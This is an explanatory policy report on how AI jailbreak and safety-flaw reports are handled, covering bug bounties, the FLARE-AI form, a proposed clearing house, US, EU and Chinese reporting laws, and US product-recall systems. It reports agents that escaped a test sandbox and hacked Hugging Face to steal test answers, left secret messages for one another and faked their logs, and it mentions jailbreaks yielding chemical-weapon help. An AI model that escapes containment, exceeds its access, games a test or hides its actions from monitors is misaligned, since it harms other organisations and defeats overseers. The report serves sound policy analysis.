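Many jailbreaks affect only the person who uses them. Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session from its reward programme, along with harmful uses that are already possible with other tools. A user who gets a chatbot to swear has not exposed anyone else's data, unlike an attacker who uses hidden text to make a stranger's AI agent leak private files.

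Google still asks people to report content problems through its products. It said in 2025 that a reward programme was not "the right format" for these problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In-product reports should include the model and the context. A training team may also learn more about common failures from thousands of ordinary users' reports than from a few ingenious attacks.

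Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a developer doesn't have to block every wording separately, and one good report can be very valuable. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 only partly supports this, because the company published a success rate for the reported technique but not for variants of it.

A bounty can also define success in advance. OpenAI now runs its biology bounty as an ongoing private programme and has doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests. An analyst can check whether a submission passes. A narrow jailbreak can't earn the full reward, although OpenAI may pay less for partial success. This answers much of OpenAI's objection from 2023, at least for the most dangerous subjects.

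The argument that a flaw affects only the user's own session works well for rude language but poorly for weapons, because the people at risk from a chemical weapon are not the ones using the chatbot. The lack of a complete fix isn't a decisive reason to dismiss reports either. Software companies never find every bug, but they still pay for reports of new ones because each fix makes attacks harder.

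More importantly, these are arguments against paying for jailbreaks, but a developer can answer a report without paying for it. Anthropic already accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 without offering a reward, and curl still accepts vulnerability reports after ending its bounty. Google's in-product button is not an adequate substitute, because reporters have no room to describe their method and don't get a reply.

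### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built *FLARE-AI* mainly to solve the routing problem. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Reporters wanted a short form, but recipients wanted more detail.

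The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question sends the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

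Mira would answer no, yes and no. She would describe the flaw and name the model, and the form would list developers, coordinators and incident databases that might need the report. She could choose among them or download the report and send it herself. The file is in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. This would make it much easier for her to warn companies whose models might have the same flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

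CERT/CC helped to develop *FLARE-AI*, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the system sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC can then publish a notice if companies don't respond. But when Zhu and colleagues released *FLARE-AI* on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few unnamed organisations. Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives the number of users or shows whether any report has led to a fix. Zhu and colleagues leave the system's effect on reporting rates and triage to future research.

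Easier reporting could also make the volume problem worse. If a false report takes 45 minutes to check and its sender sends it to ten developers, those developers will spend a total of seven and a half hours on it. Bounty programmes are currently making reports harder to submit for this reason.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would check each report once before forwarding it. In the example above, this would cut the work from seven and a half hours to 45 minutes.

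The clearing house would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they were. It would grade every jailbreak on a scale designed with the developers, and outside specialists would help judge whether the harmful answers were accurate. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the flaw before the reporter could publish it. Participating developers would fund a reward. The clearing house would also publish how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

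Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share this kind of information. The agreement should help a warning reach competitors quickly, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for figures on how much members use it. The table compares these arrangements.

| | Who can send a report | Who grades it | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLARE-AI* | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Each recipient | Organisations the reporter selects, once delivery works | Nothing, unless a recipient publishes |
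| CERT/CC | Anyone | CERT/CC, which may decline | Affected companies | A notice with dates and any statements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No common grade required so far | Other members | No figures on use |
| Proposed clearing house | People who pass an identity check | The clearing house | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | Totals, severity and time to fix |

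A clearing house would deal well with misrouted reports and duplicate work. Publishing its figures would make it more embarrassing for developers not to respond. The effect on liability is harder to predict. An independent, dated record would make it hard for a developer to deny receiving a warning, so a developer afraid of lawsuits might refuse to join. But if the clearing house sent it warnings anyway, ignoring them would be riskier. The identity check could discourage people like Mira, so ordinary users would probably still need a simpler form.

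### Security, money and compliance

A collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and *FLARE-AI* avoids part of it by not storing reports centrally. But a clearing house needs to store the prompts to test them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared examples for training classifiers. It could keep the most dangerous answers offline and delete them when testing ends, but a leak could still expose several developers at once.

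A clearing house would also need funding. The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies have funded jointly since 2012, awarded more than $1.5 million before it paused new submissions, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. About 80% of the money had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to repairs, and HackerOne said this split no longer made sense now that AI finds bugs so easily. iGuRu's *HackerOne stops bug bounty programs due to AI* reports that Node.js, which had relied on the fund, then stopped paying rewards but continued to accept and check reports. A clearing house should therefore fund its staff separately from its rewards. If the developers it graded funded both, they could also threaten to withdraw the money after bad figures.

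Developers don't have to take part in a shared intake body, and those that do may still leave reports unanswered. In 2025, CERT/CC had decades of experience and a direct route to all seven companies, but its notice records only one statement from them. CERT/CC could at least publish the problem. For a dangerous jailbreak, a shared intake body could safely publish only a general description and the number of days the developer had left it unrepaired. That might embarrass a company into acting, but only a contract or a law could require it to act.

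## What does the law require after a safety report?

The law can require a developer to tell the government about an incident, or to answer the person who reported a problem. An answer would help Mira directly by telling her what the developer had decided. A report to the government might eventually make products safer, but she might never hear of it. US and EU laws on advanced AI mostly cover reports to the government. The duties to answer come from China's rules on generative AI and from European and British laws on online content and connected devices.

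### Duties to tell the government

| Law | Who must act | What starts the clock | Deadline | What becomes public | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Nothing required |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Yearly report by a new state office | Nothing required |
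| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No publication required | Nothing required |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Companies that signed its safety chapter | Becoming aware that their model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No publication required | Nothing required |
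| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | Affected users get a warning | Nothing required |

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

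Few events count as critical safety incidents. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, and three of its four categories require actual harm. One covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, another covers death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and the third covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

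Anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident to California through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Under the law, Cal OES must review reports from developers, but "may" review reports from the public. The reporting rules don't require it to reply to a member of the public or forward the report to the developer.

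The law also lists what the portal must ask for: the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Outsiders often won't be able to answer the last question. The list doesn't include the model's name or version, which developers told Longpre and colleagues they need, but Cal OES can ask for more information.

California exempts these reports from its Public Records Act, so a journalist can't get them through a public records request. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. It doesn't have to count reports from the public that it chose not to review. A low total could mean that few incidents happened, or that Cal OES reviewed few of the reports it received.

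### The California portal's first year

The number of people who have used the portal is not yet public. The best evidence on how the law works is a major incident that the state says nobody was required to report.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards and put the models in a sealed environment. AI agents running on the models broke out, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

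That conclusion is defensible but not certain. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agrees that the hack would not have triggered a report in California, New York or Illinois. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. They considered it harder to show that the hack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

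When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public also didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to establish, but METR published them after Cal OES had testified. The state may still have been right, because the law also requires a higher risk of catastrophe.

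Arnold and Llerena use this case to object more broadly that officials often need a detailed report to tell whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but SB 53 requires a report only if those things are already true. Cal OES replies that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to leave out a stolen employee password, but it is weaker when a model escapes a test and attacks another company.

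The 15-day deadline would also have been hard to check. If a deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, someone has to be able to establish that date. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but METR and Redwood Research, who investigated with OpenAI's permission, had agreed not to examine how effectively the company investigated and fixed the problem. Slow triage of outside reports can cause the same difficulty, because a developer that opens an email after six weeks might argue that it discovered the incident only then.

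Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that ignores the law leaves no public record, but neither does one with nothing to report. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures about Anthropic and Meta models that broke into other organisations' systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents reportedly hijacked a German website.

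The state can still act without a report. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and this one also came after the companies had disclosed the hack to the public themselves.

### What California plans to change

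OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His order also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's laws. On 27 October, legislators reviewing SB 53 questioned AI company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

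The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen incident reporting, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and replace companies' own safety standards with a baseline set by the state, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wider reporting could cover cases like the Hugging Face hack, but none of the main proposals in the announcement would give members of the public a right to a reply.

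*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the expertise and evidence, the law relies on them to manage risks and disclose what they find, while the government checks their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says that how the state triages this information is one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

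This gives Cal OES a good reason to read reports from the public, even though the law doesn't require it to. These reports are among the few sources of evidence that don't depend on the developer. Requiring someone to assess every public report and tell its sender the result would fit the Carnegie approach well, provided Cal OES had enough staff to handle the false and trivial reports too.

There is a reasonable case for starting with modest requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency rules should come first because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Arnold and Llerena suggest widening reporting without much extra work by letting developers send a short notice during an emergency and the details later, and report less urgent incidents periodically.

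### New York, Illinois and compulsory audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it, whereas California allows 15 days. The two states define a critical safety incident the same way, so developers will have to report disasters sooner, but not many more kinds of incident.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any US state. An auditor could find problems that incident reports leave out, such as a backlog of unread emails about dangerous jailbreaks. But if the audit only compares a developer's conduct with its published safety framework, and the framework doesn't cover outside reports, the auditor could pass a company that never answers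 them.

METR's investigation of OpenAI illustrates why a legal right of access would help. OpenAI decided whether to admit the investigators and which period they could examine, and it asked them not to assess its response to the incident. An auditor with statutory powers should not have to accept such terms.

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of leading AI companies. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill and has an interest in defending it, says it would also have covered the Hugging Face hack. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor. The November recommendations would go further by making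 independent testing and verification compulsory.

### Separate EU deadlines for AI systems and models

The EU AI Act has different reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and for the general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

A company that provides a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company generally has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. It must report sooner if it has already established a likely link between its system and the harm.

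These deadlines will have little practical effect for some time. The first major amendment to the AI Act came into force in summer 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules.

The rules for general-purpose models came first. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply, gives exact deadlines for the first report:

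| Serious incident | Deadline after the company learns its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign, so it has not accepted the deadlines, but it still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act.

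The code covers much more than SB 53. If one person died after following a chatbot's advice, a signatory would probably have 10 days to report it, but the death alone would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The public doesn't get these reports.

Signatories of the code also agree to look for serious incidents in places such as news reports, research papers and social media. They agree to tell users and other third parties how to report incidents to the company or the AI Office. The code lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of ways to monitor a model after release, but it doesn't require companies to reply to anyone who uses them.

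Independent evaluators get better terms if a signatory gives them access to study a model's most serious risks. The signatory must not retaliate against them if they follow its disclosure policy and certain other rules. That policy can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company hears of the findings, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's security policy, by comparison, sets no such limit. The 30-business-day limit would not help Mira, because she is an ordinary user, not one of these evaluators.

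People can also complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the AI Act. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but complaining does not entitle the person who complained to an answer from the developer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

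The law probably covers AI products that people install, such as a coding assistant, more clearly than a chatbot that they visit in a browser. It also applies only to security problems. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to a vulnerability that a researcher has found but no attacker has used.

An outsider can voluntarily report a vulnerability to the authorities, who must inform the manufacturer if attackers are already exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and must fix vulnerabilities without delay. These rules set no deadline for replying to the person who reported the vulnerability.

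### Duties to answer the reporter

| Law | Who must answer | Whose report counts | Deadline | What becomes public | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, Article 15 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Anyone's | The provider sets and publishes it | The procedure and the time limit | The outcome |
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host users' content | Anyone who reports illegal content | "Without undue delay" | Yearly totals and median times | Receipt, decision and ways to appeal |
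| UK connected products rules | Makers of consumer connected products | Anyone who reports a security issue | The maker sets and publishes it | A contact and the expected response times | Acknowledgement and status updates |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Monthly updates | Nothing required | Progress of the investigation and any action taken |

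China comes closest to giving someone like Mira a right to an answer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 15, providers must set up a convenient way for people to submit complaints and reports, and publish how they handle them and how long feedback will take. They must deal with complaints promptly and tell people the result. Someone using a public Huawei chatbot in China should therefore have a way to complain about it, even though Huawei's disclosure policy didn't mention AI in 2025.

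Article 15 lets the provider choose its own time limit for answering complaints, and the provider can satisfy the duty to answer by rejecting the complaint. It doesn't have to publish how many complaints it received or how often it met the limit. The system also helps to enforce China's rules on illegal content, which restrict political speech. A provider could therefore answer many complaints without fixing many safety flaws. To find out how well Article 15 works for safety reports, someone would have to submit real reports and record the replies.

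The Digital Services Act (DSA), in full effect since February 2024, has the most detailed complaint process of these laws. The process applies to hosting services, such as social networks, which store content for their users. When someone reports illegal content and leaves contact details, the service must confirm receipt, then tell them its decision and how to challenge it. It must also disclose any automation it used to reach the decision.

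Larger online platforms must accept appeals for at least six months and can't leave the decision on an appeal entirely to software. A reporter who still disagrees can go to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want roughly the same appeal rights for people who report jailbreaks.

The DSA also requires hosting services, apart from most small companies, to publish annual figures, including the number of notices they receive, the action they take and their median time to act. Platforms must also publish the number of appeals, the median time to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms need an annual independent audit that covers how they handle notices. European law therefore already treats response times and reversals as figures that companies can measure, publish and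 have audited.

But the DSA fits chatbots poorly. It concerns illegal content that a service stores for its users, and a chatbot's private answer probably doesn't count. Mira's overdose advice, though dangerous, might not be illegal either. The case for applying the DSA would be stronger if a user had published a chat with clearly illegal content on a public page hosted by the developer.

Since 29 April 2024, the UK has required makers of consumer connected products, such as smart speakers and baby monitors, to publish a contact for security reports. They must also say when someone who reports a problem can expect an acknowledgement, and status updates until the maker resolves it. The information must be free and in English, and people must be able to see it without giving personal details.

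The rule sets no maximum time, so a maker could promise to first acknowledge a report after 60 days. But the reporter would know what to expect, and an auditor could check whether the maker kept its promise. A similar rule for AI developers would add little work for companies that already have a staffed reporting channel. It would fill several gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, such as the missing response time for Anthropic's model-safety email address.

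SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to answer safety reports, but only those from insiders. They must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report certain serious dangers and violations. They must also send the person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. A developer can ignore an outsider who reports the same danger, even though California's legislature evidently considers regular replies practical for some safety reports.

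### A serious flaw that has harmed nobody

Suppose Tomas, a chemist, finds a universal jailbreak for a leading chatbot. The jailbroken chatbot gives him accurate, detailed help with making a chemical weapon. He emails the developer on 1 March 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws will be in force. There is no sign that anyone else has used the jailbreak.

| Law | Does Tomas's report start a clock? | Reason |
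|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | The flaw has hurt nobody, and the model has not deceived its developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No deadline for an incident report | The flaw has not led to a serious incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | No attacker is exploiting a vulnerability |
| EU Digital Services Act | Almost certainly not | He is reporting a flaw, not illegal content that a user has stored |
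| UK connected products rules | Usually not | A chatbot on a website is not a connected product |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes, if the provider offers the chatbot to the public in mainland China | Article 15 covers complaints and reports from the public |

In China, the deadline would be whatever period the provider had published. If it had promised feedback within 15 days, Tomas should hear the outcome by 16 March. In the UK, he might also be entitled to the promised acknowledgement if the flaw had been in a smart speaker and counted as a security issue.

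The EU code could require some action even if it sets no deadline for an incident report. Signatories have to revise the risk report they give the AI Office if they have good reason to think its safety case no longer holds. A jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with chemical weapons could be such a reason, especially if the risk report relied on the safeguards that Tomas bypassed. But the developer would first have to read his email and agree that the jailbreak was serious. It could then revise the risk report without telling him.

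Tomas could also use California's portal, but his report would not describe a critical safety incident, and Cal OES could decline to review it.

Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak on 20 March and two people suffer serious injuries. If the developer has signed the EU code and learns on 22 March that its model was involved, it must report to the AI Office by 6 April. If one of the victims has died, the deadline is 1 April. California, New York and Illinois would still require no report, because the harm is far below their threshold for a catastrophe and the developer hasn't lost control of the model. Tomas's email would be important evidence of what the developer could have known three weeks earlier, but neither the EU code nor the state laws would require anyone to answer it.

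## How do product recall systems act on complaints?

Tomas's email triggered no legal deadline in the US, because the jailbreak had not yet hurt anyone. If he had found that a space heater could catch fire, its maker would probably have had to tell the government within days, even if no house had burned down. US agencies have run recall systems for consumer goods, cars and medical devices for decades, and all three systems use complaints from ordinary people as evidence. The responses those people get vary widely.

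### A complaint about a heater

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products such as toys and heaters, takes complaints through a website, SaferProducts.gov. Users, relatives, lawyers, engineers and people who only saw someone else using a product may file one, according to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CPSC doesn't publish complaints that are only about price or quality.

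Suppose Lena's new heater starts smoking on Monday 1 March 2027, and she reports it to CPSC the same day. Staff check that her report contains the minimum information the law requires and, "where practicable", send it to the maker within five business days, by 8 March. This can take longer if the maker has gone out of business or staff can't find a valid address. If they send the report on 8 March, CPSC publishes it ten business days later, on 22 March.

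The maker can't prevent publication just by objecting. It can comment as often as it likes, and CPSC will publish a comment beside Lena's report if the maker asks and leaves staff enough time to review the text. CPSC may delay a report past the tenth day only if it has already decided that something in it is materially inaccurate, and then only briefly, to correct the error.

Lena's name stays out of the database. Under the U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database*, CPSC may give her contact details to the maker only with her written consent, and the maker may use them only to verify the report. CPSC also accepts anonymous reports but cannot legally publish them. Someone who is nervous about the maker but wants the report published would therefore need to give CPSC a name, but can withhold consent to share it with the maker.

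Lena gets a confirmation email. If she had phoned or written instead, she would have received a letter asking her to check the details, according to an archived CPSC page. The maker may contact her if she agreed to share her contact details. CPSC's *FAQs For Consumers* says an investigator may also interview her by phone or visit the scene. But she has no right to any of this. CPSC says its staff examine every report but receive too many to investigate and answer each one.

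So Lena may never get a substantive response, but within about three weeks she can see that her report reached the maker and whether the maker chose to comment publicly. Mira, by contrast, had to wait 90 days and publish her own account.

### When the maker has to report

Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers have a separate duty to tell CPSC about dangerous products. They must do so within 24 hours of obtaining information that, for example, a defect could create a substantial risk of injury. CPSC says this duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, and its staff advise companies to report when in doubt.

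A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows what a reasonable, prompt investigation would have uncovered. If Lena's report reaches the maker on 8 March and leaves it unsure, the investigation should end by 22 March and any report to CPSC would be due the next day. If one smoking heater is enough to make the danger obvious, the maker doesn't get the extra two weeks to investigate.

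Under this presumption, a heater company that left Lena's complaint unopened for six weeks could not easily argue that it had only just learned of the problem. An AI developer might be able to make that argument under California's SB 53.

A company must report unless it actually knows that someone else has adequately informed CPSC. A retailer therefore can't assume that the manufacturer has reported, and a manufacturer that wants to keep quiet has to worry that its retailers will report.

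The public sees much less of these company reports than of Lena's. CPSC generally can't disclose them unless it has filed a legal complaint, reached a settlement, published a safety finding or obtained the company's consent. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report early, but it usually prevents outsiders from checking whether a maker met the 24-hour deadline.

Companies must also report certain lawsuits, and under the law, doing so is not an admission that the product is defective. This protection applies to lawsuit reports, but it is one way to address the worry that a written record will help plaintiffs. Companies that don't report face penalties. The median civil settlement rose from about $7.2 million in 2015–2020 to more than $9.3 million in 2020–2025, although the number of settlements fell over the decade, according to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging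 Hard* (2026).

### Fast Track recalls

A company's report doesn't automatically lead to a recall. CPSC staff assess it and often conclude that the defect isn't serious enough to need corrective action. If they think it is, they normally make a preliminary determination that the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard, then negotiate a plan with the company.

Under the Fast Track programme, a company can avoid that finding by acting quickly. It must stop selling the product immediately and offer consumers a refund, repair or replacement. The plan has to be ready to carry out within 20 working days. If Lena's heater company reported on 23 March, that would be 20 April. CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* lists what the plan must include:

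- a refund, or a tested repair or replacement with technical documents to support it
- a press release issued jointly with CPSC
- a poster for shops, a notice on the company's homepage and social media posts
- letters to everyone in the distribution chain
- a plan for getting the products back.

Consumers get a faster recall, and in return the company avoids an official finding against its product. This works less well if the company hasn't understood the fault, because a quick repair may not be the right one. That is presumably why CPSC insists on testing. Products that may break a mandatory safety standard don't qualify, and staff can remove a company that fails to keep up.

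CPSC also keeps the company better informed than it keeps Lena. It emails the company copies of all its submissions, updates on the case, reminders of deadlines and contact details for the staff responsible. CPSC evidently has software that can do this, but it built the software for companies, which are far fewer than the people who complain.

If a company refuses to recall a product, CPSC can publish its own warning or start legal proceedings to force a recall. LexBlog reports that these warnings increased by more than 700% between 2021 and 2025, and that CPSC plans to continue issuing them.

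### After the announcement

The company then sends CPSC a progress report every month. According to CPSC's *Monthly Progress Report System*, the company uses the form to report how many units the recall covers, how many it has corrected, how it has notified consumers, and whether there have been new incidents. A law firm's client alert, *Recall Progress Reports and Coming Changes*, says the reports typically continue for a year. The public can download data from these reports for recalls since August 2022 from CPSC's *Monthly Progress Reports* page.

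CPSC staff also do their own "recall effectiveness checks". An earlier GAO audit of the agency found that they confirm, for example, that shops have taken the product off their shelves and put up the required notice. A shop visit can't show whether Lena still has her heater plugged in, so the company's count of corrected units still matters. When the company believes it has done all it reasonably can, it may ask CPSC to close the file. Staff decide whether to do so, and nobody has to consult the people who complained.

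In a round of deregulation in September 2026, the CPSC removed rules including those on aerosols containing CFCs and an obsolete standard for bicycle helmets, but left the reporting duties and complaint database unchanged (CPSC, 2026). The agency lacks a quorum of commissioners. Before losing it, the commissioners delegated almost all their powers to the chairman, so one official can approve decisions that a commission would normally take by vote. No court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*.

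### Complaints and petitions about cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from car owners. It gives each owner a reference number and publishes the complaint without personal details. Staff may call the owner for more information, but they don't have to give the owner a decision. They mostly look for patterns, such as fifty brake failures in the same model, because a single failure might be bad luck.

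A cluster of complaints can prompt an investigation. In December 2026, for example, NHTSA was investigating nearly 262,000 Jeep Grand Cherokee SUVs after complaints of possible brake booster failures (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 262,000 Jeep SUVs face federal review over potential brake assist failure*). Larger manufacturers also send NHTSA quarterly counts of complaints, injury claims and warranty repairs, so a complaint made only to the manufacturer may still add to a total that investigators see.

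An owner who wants an answer can file a petition instead. The U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* lets "any interested person" ask the government to decide whether to order a recall. The petitioner needn't own the car or have suffered an accident, but must give supporting facts and briefly describe the order they want.

NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. Before deciding, it reviews the technical evidence and may hold a public meeting, where people can present evidence but can't cross-examine witnesses. It must notify the petitioner of its decision and, if it denies the petition, publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

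A denial doesn't necessarily mean that the car is safe, because NHTSA may also consider its priorities, its resources and its chances of winning if the manufacturer challenges a recall order in court. A grant leads to an investigation, as NHTSA (2014) set out in an earlier edition of the rules, but the investigation may find no defect.

Petitions take more work to write and answer than complaints, which limits how many the agency receives and makes it feasible to give each one a reasoned reply. People with good evidence can use a petition to insist on a decision, and anyone with a vague suspicion can still file a complaint in a few minutes.

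### How a car recall proceeds

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires a manufacturer to report to NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety or that a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard. A complaint alone doesn't start the five-day period. A slow company can argue that its engineers were still investigating, which gives it more room to defend a delay than it has under CPSC's presumption. NHTSA can investigate the defect itself and ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order one after giving the manufacturer a chance to present its case.

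Manufacturers must notify owners within 60 days of filing the defect report, a limit that NHTSA introduced in a rule published in the Federal Register (2013). If the repair isn't ready, owners get an interim notice and another when it is. Suppose a manufacturer determines on 1 March 2027 that a brake part is dangerous:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Defect report to NHTSA | 8 March 2027 |
| Letters to owners, if the report goes in on 8 March | 7 May 2027 |
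| First quarterly progress report, if the letters announce a repair and go out in May | 30 July 2027 |

The quarterly reports give cumulative totals of vehicles recalled, vehicles repaired, and vehicles inspected and found not to need repair. They also count the vehicles the manufacturer couldn't reach, broken down by reason, such as export, theft or scrapping. FindLaw's copy of the regulation, current to January 2025, requires these reports for six quarters. A 2021 federal infrastructure law requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. The quarterly reporting rule was still in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* in June 2026.

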